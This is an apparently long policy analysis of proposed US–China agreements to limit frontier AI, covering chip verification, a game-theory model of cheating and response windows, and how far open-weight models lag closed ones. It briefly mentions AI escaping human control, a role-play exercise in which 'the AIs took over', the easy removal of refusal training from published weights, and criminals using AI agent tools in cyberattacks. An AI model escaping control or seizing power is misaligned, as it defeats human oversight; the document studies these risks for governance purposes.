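New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Somebody might get round the codes, so the plan adds a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. Destroying them there would be less likely to start a war than firing missiles at data centres in Virginia. Kokotajlo wants a government that destroys them to lose so much that it would do so only to prevent something worse.

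Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes what might happen if nobody destroyed the chips. In the scenario, total compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion becomes about five times faster with every tenfold increase in compute. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5 × 5 = 25 times faster) and about 14 hours in 2040 (625 times faster).

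A government might well decide not to destroy a cheating rival's chips. Nuclear deterrence works because each side fears retaliation, but under Plan A the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a rival that cheated. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the new American chips in response, China would lose its own new data centres too and fall further behind. Forethought calculates that in 2040 China would have about half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed the new chips, because the older chips that a rival could not destroy are mostly American.

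Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might let a cheating country proceed if they thought the danger was modest. He argues that the world would still have gained several years to study the problem. The value of those years depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. If it would almost certainly end in catastrophe, a faster intelligence explosion could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A might create the danger it was meant to avoid.

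Forethought would instead freeze the construction of data centres and chip factories first and let software improve slowly. If this went badly, governments could still build data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish ones their economies relied on. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative". He still prefers Plan A, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because extra compute would let developers use methods that are safer but less efficient.

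### One agency or one laboratory

Other proposals would create a single authority. In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Companies would still build the models, but an AI agency of this kind would inspect any project above a certain size, test whether it met safety standards and restrict how its developer could use the result.

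The draft agreement's technical body resembles such an agency but has less independence. The United States and China could veto its decisions and dismiss its director-general, and each would run its own checks in parallel. These terms weaken the body but may make it more acceptable to two governments that would not trust anyone else to tell them whether the other was cheating. An agency would also need a standard to apply. Its inspectors could count chips and calculations but could not certify that a superintelligence was safe, because nobody knows how to test for that yet.

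A joint laboratory would go further and replace the competing developers. Also in 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium", the only institution in the world that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Without rivals, its members could decide how much time to spend on safety. The United States proposed a similar monopoly for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

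Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds two main problems with a joint laboratory. It might need more cooperation than states have ever managed, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any of its members. Governments therefore have reason to hesitate before creating one. Scher and colleagues would leave it until later, and suggest that a carefully monitored global project might be one of the conditions for lifting the ban they propose.

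| Design | Who may train frontier models | Who sets the limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement | Nobody, apart from exempted uses | US–China council, by consensus | Technical body and each government's own inspectors |
| Plan A | Companies in many countries, under a shared ceiling | National regulators, after bargaining between governments | Other governments, rival companies and the public |
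| Agency like the IAEA | Companies and states that meet its standards | The agency and its members | The agency |
| Joint laboratory | Only the laboratory | Its member states | Its member states |

### When should the limits end?

Finke examined eight earlier agreements, on subjects from battleships to the ozone layer, and found that none specified conditions for ending the agreement. Their exit provisions mostly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached. An AI agreement needs to set conditions for ending, since most of its supporters see the limits as temporary and eventually want the benefits of advanced AI.

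When to lift the limits depends on their purpose. If the purpose is to stop AI from escaping human control, governments can relax them once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would look for a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. They add that world leaders might also want answers to unemployment and the concentration of power. Adding purposes may win the agreement more supporters, but it also creates more reasons to keep the limits in place.

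None of the obvious conditions for ending the limits works well alone. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to restart at full speed. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that much more capable models are safe, and anyone who wanted the limits to continue could stage an accident. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but might not accept its verdict.

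A technical test could also mislead them. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output on ten tasks. They often succeeded on individual tasks, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result might have lifted its limits too early.

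Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could leave early because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

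This arrangement favours governments that want the limits to end, since they could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Under the draft agreement, either the United States or China could block a higher limit indefinitely. Scher and colleagues say a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

Plan A doubts that any deal would last much beyond 2040, so it aims for that date. Astral Codex Ten cites the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which held for decades until Russia suspended the last one in 2023, three years before it expired. A longer delay would also allow more time for someone to train a dangerous model on hidden chips, and ordinary hardware would become powerful enough to train one. Meanwhile the world would still face the risk of nuclear war and pandemics, which safe superintelligence might help to prevent. Kokotajlo says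 he might favour a plan much closer to a complete halt if he became convinced that countries could keep a stable deal for decades.

### What are the chances?

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates that even if they do, there is a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone", but he thinks every alternative is worse. He thinks publishing all frontier research is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. Scher and colleagues give no odds for their agreement, but they write that the political will for it does not exist yet.

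China's interest in a deal is also uncertain. Plan A assumes that China would accept one because it is behind in AI and fears what the United States could do with a large lead. The critique of the plan replies that China is only about eight months behind and leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity generation, so its leaders may not feel they need a deal. In reply, a Plan A author conceded this but pointed out that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China were catching up. Even so, there may be no moment when both governments feel threatened enough to sign.

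Kokotajlo now thinks the first step should be for the United States to regulate its own companies, before it approaches China, because an offer is more believable from a government that has already accepted some of the burden. For instance, a law could require developers to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by a quarter to a half, and thinks China would gain only a little ground because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. If he is right, a single country could start the process without waiting for a treaty.

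### Objections to both plans

Both plans need competent governments. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the America of Plan A "makes only good choices", while other countries behave as they normally would. Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. But he argues that somebody has to judge what is safe on any route to superintelligence, and that published research would let academics and rival companies point out mistakes. He thinks people who don't trust regulators to make that judgement should support a complete shutdown instead.

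The draft agreement requires less day-to-day judgement, because counting calculations is easier than deciding whether a new method is safe. But its officials would have to decide which research to ban, and successive governments would have to keep the ban in place for decades. The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises in which the United States and China start out wanting something like Plan A. These usually went much better than its other exercises. In one that failed, governments restricted compute for several years but made little progress on alignment. Then a new administration lifted the restrictions and the AIs took over. This exercise shows how a long pause could be wasted, though such games cannot show how likely an outcome is, because the players decide how the AIs behave.

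An agreement could also entrench the countries that now lead in AI. The draft gives the United States and China control of the council and denies advanced chips to countries that don't join. Other powerful states could join the council, but the existing members would decide which. Under Plan A, other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth but little say in the rules.

In other respects Plan A would do the opposite of protecting the leaders. The shares of compute that Forethought takes from the scenario change like this:

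| | Before the deal | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Published research would also help other companies and countries catch up. Forethought worries that if the deal then failed, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. The US government may therefore be less willing to accept a plan that spreads power widely enough to satisfy most countries.

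The danger may also be overstated, and then both plans would give up benefits for nothing. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more than governments tolerate from nuclear power. They would also let people keep their existing AI. Kokotajlo expects that existing models alone could change the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

Plan A promises much more than that, but the rapid growth it promises depends on the same forecast as its warning. If AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, people would still have to pay for the inspections, build data centres in inconvenient places and wait longer for whatever better models could have done. Astral Codex Ten is therefore too generous in saying that the plan won't matter much "one way or the other" in that case.

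Governments could reduce that downside by phasing the agreement in. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version that begins with transparency and trust-building measures, and restricts training only as political support grows. But they warn that chips will spread and training methods will improve in the meantime, so the longer governments wait for evidence, the harder the agreement will be to enforce.

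## Could each side check that the others comply, and for how long?

The draft agreement and Plan A both assume that the United States and China will distrust each other, so each government would need to learn of a breach early enough to respond. Banned training would be much easier to find than banned research, because training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, while a researcher may need only a handful to discover a method that makes the next model cheaper to train.

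### What inspectors could see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that declared chips do only what the agreement allows.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could register every new AI chip and track it to a data centre.

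Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. An inspector could know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, but smaller ones look increasingly ordinary:

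| Size in H100 chips | Power use | What a satellite might notice | Time to perform 10²⁴ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling plant too large for the building | About 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or supermarket | About 11 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing unusual; the site fits in a 12-metre container | About 16 weeks |

The last column uses the assumption in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement that 16 H100s can perform 10²² calculations in about a week. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, but a site slightly too small for satellites to find could exceed that limit within days. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much easier to police, since the same site would need about four months to reach it.

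Electricity records have a similar weakness. A 10-megawatt data centre stands out to a power company, but so do cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and large hospitals. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried to hide a site might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because hidden sites are hard to find.

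### What leaves little trace

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those methods took fewer than eight H100s, or the equivalent, to develop. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them, so much of the research it bans could take place on unmonitored chips.

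However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would need a bigger cluster to find out which ones would succeed. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the code of every large training run for methods that nobody knew before the ban. This would stop a government from using its secret discoveries in the data centres that inspectors watch, though not in a hidden one.

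Secret projects also need people, who may reveal them. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find such projects, partly because so few researchers can advance the frontier. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, though, a secret project will still need chips but hardly any people who could expose it.

The theft of AI knowledge may leave no trace. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, and a government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove it had destroyed every copy. A valuable training method can be even easier to carry, since a researcher may be able to explain it in conversation.

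### Counting missiles and checking chips

The START treaties are the best-known model for inspections between rivals. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Its successor, New START, required each side to declare its long-range missiles and heavy bombers and give each one an identifying number. Each side could conduct up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors chose a declared base and compared what they found there with the list, rather than searching the whole country.

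Such visits can be very open. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading American inspectors to a Soviet test site to watch the first missile destroyed under an earlier treaty. But inspections can stop before a treaty expires. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that Washington and Moscow extended New START for five years from February 2021. Russia then suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

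An AI agreement could copy the declarations, serial numbers and surprise visits. But inspectors would learn less from counting chips, because the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions and to train a banned model on the same day. They would also need to know what the chips had been used for.

One proposed method uses records of training runs. The developer keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals. An inspector picks a stretch between two saved copies, runs it again on a trusted machine and checks that the result matches. Inspectors look for undeclared runs by comparing the recorded work with the total the data centre could have done, which they estimate from its power use. If the chips ran at full power for 90 days and the records cover only 60, the developer has to account for the other 30.

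Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks. Three use technology and three use people. With some of Scher's proposals added, they compare like this:

| Check | What it could reveal | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Yes, if governments grant access |
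| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Yes, but they depend on how loyal the participants are |
| Intelligence agencies | Hidden sites, purchases and recruitment | Yes, but other countries may not believe the findings |
| Reruns of recorded training, with power meters | False records and undeclared work | No; inspectors need sensors and ways to detect faked data |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Differences between declared and actual work | No; engineers must build the devices and methods of analysis |
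| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Partly; no version can yet withstand a determined state |
| AI review of research code | Banned methods | Partly; existing tools look mainly for bugs |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but expected that states could evade the technical checks until engineers made substantial progress. A year later, Scher still listed methods of checking chip use among those that need a lot of development.

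Until those methods work, inspectors could switch chips off and check that they stay off. That would be reliable at declared sites, but people would lose the services the chips had provided.

### Leaks in today's chip controls

US export controls are already a large-scale attempt to decide where AI chips may go, but some chips are smuggled past them. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong commercial reasons to deny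 it, but it doesn't show how many chips get through.

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to detect smuggling, but Huang wrote that "no company alone" could stop it.

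The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also described reports of Chinese developers using advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Counting chips would not reveal this, because every chip would be where its owner said it was. To detect it, inspectors would need to know who was renting the chips.

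Smuggling today could weaken a treaty later, because smuggled chips often leave no sales record to follow. The AI Futures Project expects governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips under Plan A. At that rate, they would miss about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips, enough for thirty secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. China has never agreed to the American controls, but under a treaty it would promise to declare its chips and admit inspectors. Most smugglers would then have to hide from both governments. A government that decided to cheat, however, could hide chips far better than a smuggler can.

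### How long would a warning be useful?

A warning helps only if it comes before the cheat gains a decisive advantage. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls this period the response window and models how it changes while two countries pause. The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If F is the leader's capability and B is the follower's, the follower progresses at this rate:

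dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. Its initial speed is a, and it accelerates at the rate γ as the follower gets more compute. The function φ represents how much research speeds up as models improve. The rest is diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower through theft, published research or published weights. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap, and it stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

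In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, δ is 10.6 per cent, and diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, and must rely on its own slower research. It therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Suppose both countries pause, and compute continues to double every six months. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year, and 5.74 months if it started after two years.

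Whether the pause holds depends on what each government would gain by cheating. Gan gives both governments the same payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 3.2 for advancing secretly while the other never responds;
- 0.6 for waiting while the other advances.

Without monitoring, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma. If inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, their chance of discovering it within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they discover it in time, the other government resumes development, and the cheat's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. An honest government's payoff is 2.5, so for honesty to be at least as good as cheating, m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)], or 0.383.

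Monitoring also costs each government 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. Cooperation is therefore possible only if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η

where C is the payoff when both pause, R is the payoff when both race, and η is the cost per unit of monitoring. In words, enough monitoring to deter cheating must cost no more than either side gains from cooperating.

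With these numbers, the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this minimum at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would do better by racing than by paying for the inspections.

Deterrence in this model is also quite weak, because it needs only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. Anyone who cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both governments spent their whole gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, cheating would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time. A government that regards a rival's superintelligence as a mortal danger is unlikely to accept those odds.

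### What would change the date?

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A government needs two months to restart after a warning | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower verifiably matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
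| The follower relies less on diffusion, which supplies 61% of its initial progress | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |

The 31.8-month mark is the end of the period the model covers, not a date when cooperation breaks down. Gan assumes a three-year pause, and a side that started cheating after that point would not have time to catch up before the pause ended.

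Shared safety research makes the pause safer, though it does not slow down a side that cheats. Because the pause is safer, governments have more to lose by ending it and will pay for more monitoring. The improvement would disappear if checking the safety research raised the cost of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

A more equal rival depends less on copying the leader, so it leaves less time to respond. With as much compute as the leader, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could then begin only if monitoring cost no more than about 64 per cent of the original amount. Plan A would make the United States and China more equal by giving China a larger share of the world's compute and publishing frontier research. It also needs its pause to last five years.

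Governments could stop Gan's clock by stopping the growth of compute, because the follower's catch-up time would stay the same throughout the pause if no country gained chips. This is a strong reason to prefer Forethought's proposal, which would freeze the construction of data centres and chip factories first.

### Why slowing down alone can raise the risk

Gan also considers a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. Each country can cause a catastrophe, either by using a very capable model or by training a more capable one. Safety research reduces both dangers, but the rival learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

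One policy, a monthly risk ceiling, slows the leader just enough to keep its own risk below a fixed level. Without a rival, the ceiling would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a rival racing, it raises the worldwide chance from 80 to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to almost catch up. For some months, two countries then have extremely capable models instead of one.

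Making researchers use an older model, much as Amodei's proposed waiting period would, also backfires in this example. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68 per cent but raises the worldwide risk from 80 to 87 per cent.

An early pause works much better. If the leader stops for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the worldwide risk falls to 29 per cent. But this assumes that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower continues anyway, the risk is 94 per cent with the pause and 99 per cent without it.

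### How much can the model prove?

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Nobody knows what it would cost to detect a secret AI project at a given rate. The general result, that a warning has to come sooner if a rival can cheat faster each year, is much more reliable.

In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's example, a leader that paused for the full three years while the follower cheated would still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or make threats.

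Another assumption is that a government will resume development when it catches a rival cheating. It may not want to if racing is too dangerous. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 per cent risk of catastrophe in a race, a threat to resume isn't believable until six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, so cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk is much lower, cooperation barely works because governments gain too little from a pause to justify the monitoring.

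Governments may also hesitate to enforce an agreement for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront countries that break arms treaties because it wants to protect the negotiations. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce an agreement. That is plausible for the leaders who sign the agreement but less so for their successors.

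Finally, every finding in the model is true and public. Real inspectors would sometimes raise false alarms, and an accused government would call the finding a false alarm whether or not it was one.

### When inspections are themselves a threat

Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but leaves out the harm that inspectors could do by learning too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this risk the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough to show that a country is complying without revealing so much that its rival gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

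They find this problem in three very different periods. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War even when it had no weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors' findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor by itself.

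Spotting a large data centre by satellite is the AI equivalent of counting warships. Inspecting one from the inside is more dangerous for the host. An inspector checking training code for banned methods could also learn the host's best permitted ones and take them home, and a map of the power and cooling systems would help someone sabotage the data centre. Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors.

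Baker and colleagues hope to solve this with monitoring devices that both countries would examine before installation. A small computer that both had secured would analyse the data, so inspectors would learn whether the work complied with the agreement without seeing the code. If such devices worked, they would considerably weaken Coe and Vaynman's objection. Until then, governments have most reason to refuse the checks that reveal most about how chips are used.

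Plan A would instead publish the research, so inspectors would have less to steal. But publication also speeds up diffusion, which shortens the response window. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and faster diffusion would shorten it.

Rivals do occasionally accept intrusive inspections. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home can make governments more willing to take that risk. START I fits this account, since Gorbachev signed it less than five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. Diplomats can't arrange such an opportunity, but they can have a tested inspection method ready for it.

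### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) argues that governments should prepare now even if they don't yet want to slow AI down. It lists 15 developments that could make a system of limits like the draft agreement's unworkable. Barnett thinks governments could reverse four of them, such as company lobbying or a refusal to admit inspectors. Six others, including the spread of untracked chips, would be hard to reverse. The remaining five would be almost impossible to reverse: better algorithms, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, and the creation, release or escape of a catastrophically dangerous model.

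His argument begins with the difference between training a model and running it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. Governments therefore have a realistic chance of controlling dangerous AI only before somebody trains it. This step is convincing because it is hard to find even 1,000 chips or to prove that a file no longer exists.

Barnett then argues that limits on training will stop working as algorithms improve. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Scher and colleagues use the lower rate. At the higher rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today could be matched in less than 14 months by one that takes 10²², the draft agreement's reporting threshold.

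Those rates come from an industry that can experiment freely on huge clusters. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, and cites evidence that the benefits of several important improvements depend on the scale of training. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly under an agreement, but little slows them while governments are deciding whether to make one.

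The least certain step concerns which models are too dangerous to create. Barnett includes any model that could substantially help develop a catastrophic one, or that someone could modify to do so. He also says people could keep using today's models because they are not dangerous in this sense. But developers already use their models in AI research. If that help counts as substantial, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments will also have to monitor how people use existing models.

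Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning would justify acting at any time, because no evidence could show that it was too soon. It is persuasive only where preparation is cheap or useful for other reasons. Registering large stocks of chips, requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities and paying engineers to test monitoring devices all seem to qualify, and none would commit a government to a pause.

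Some of his other proposals have greater drawbacks. He wants fewer AI chips sold directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but those companies would gain even more control over who can use AI.

He also wants export controls to keep chip-making equipment in few hands. But Chan's testimony points to a risk that the controls would push Chinese companies to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. If that happened, inspectors would have a second supply chain to watch, and they could enter its factories only if Beijing agreed.

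## What can a policy do about models that anyone can download?

Chip registers and inspections might limit who trains the next frontier model, but they can do little about a model whose weights are already public. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and the leading developers of open models are Chinese. Governments can still influence which weights developers publish, when they publish them, and how well everyone else has prepared by then.

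### What a developer gives up

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. No developer could disable a model that people had already downloaded.

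A company that runs its own model can watch for abuse, ban customers and repair its safeguards when somebody gets around them. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. People can pass the files on and copy them to private computers, where nobody else sees how they use them. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily.

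Hardware costs temporarily limit who can run the most capable open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that these models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

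### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an index that combines several tests into one score. The lag for each open model is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights came out. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Nobody had published a better open model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

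The lag has no clear trend. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind, and Kimi K3 (summer 2026) was 95 days behind. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 sets of test questions and finds that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

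For a policy about dangerous abilities, a test of the ability itself is more useful than an overall score. AISI measured hacking skills with 70 short tasks and with simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but it was nearly seven months behind on the simulated networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models had caught up somewhat.

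The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were comparable to those of a closed model from February 2026, although its overall ability was closer to that of one from December 2025. By October, Z.ai had a stronger open model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

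All of these studies measure how long open models took to match older closed ones, and the next step could be harder or easier. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. The lag could also be longer than measured, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, and the developer may have had the ability privately for some time before that.

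### What the lag buys

The lag gives defenders time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and the day anyone can download it. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced what it called "a significant step up in cyber capability". As KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains, two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, in which the testers had planted no flaw. Suppose open models follow at the speeds measured so far, counting from that day:

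| Measure | Lag | When an open model would have the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 64 days | 3 February 2027 |
| Overall score, best open model on 3 December (Raschka) | 93 days | 4 March 2027 |
| Hacking tests (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | April to July 2027 |
| Hacking tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months | June to July 2027 |
| Private tests of many abilities (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months | August to October 2027 |

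Suppose software makers need two months to find and repair the flaws that the new models can find, and their customers need another two months to install the repairs. The repairs would then be in place at the start of April. If the lag is 93 days, attackers could use an open model against unrepaired systems for about four weeks. If it is six months, defenders would have two months to spare. The hacking tests are the best guide here, and they suggest that defenders would finish in time, though perhaps only just, if staged access gives them the closed model at the beginning.

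Slowing only the closed developers could shorten the window. Suppose a new ability first appears six weeks late because Anthropic delayed a training run, while Moonshot keeps to its schedule. The open version would still arrive on the same date, so a 93-day window would shrink to 51 days. The window would shrink less if Moonshot learns a lot from Anthropic's models, since Moonshot would then be delayed too. A rule that delays the publication of weights lengthens the window and gives defenders more time.

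### What attackers have done so far

The best evidence of harm is the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports the centre's explanation that attackers are reusing software security teams wrote to test their own defences. The software lets AI agents attack a network, and attackers ran it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

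According to the same account, however, the attackers exploited no new kind of weakness, and the tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker couldn't. The tools did make their attacks faster, more persistent and less expensive. But the attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier.

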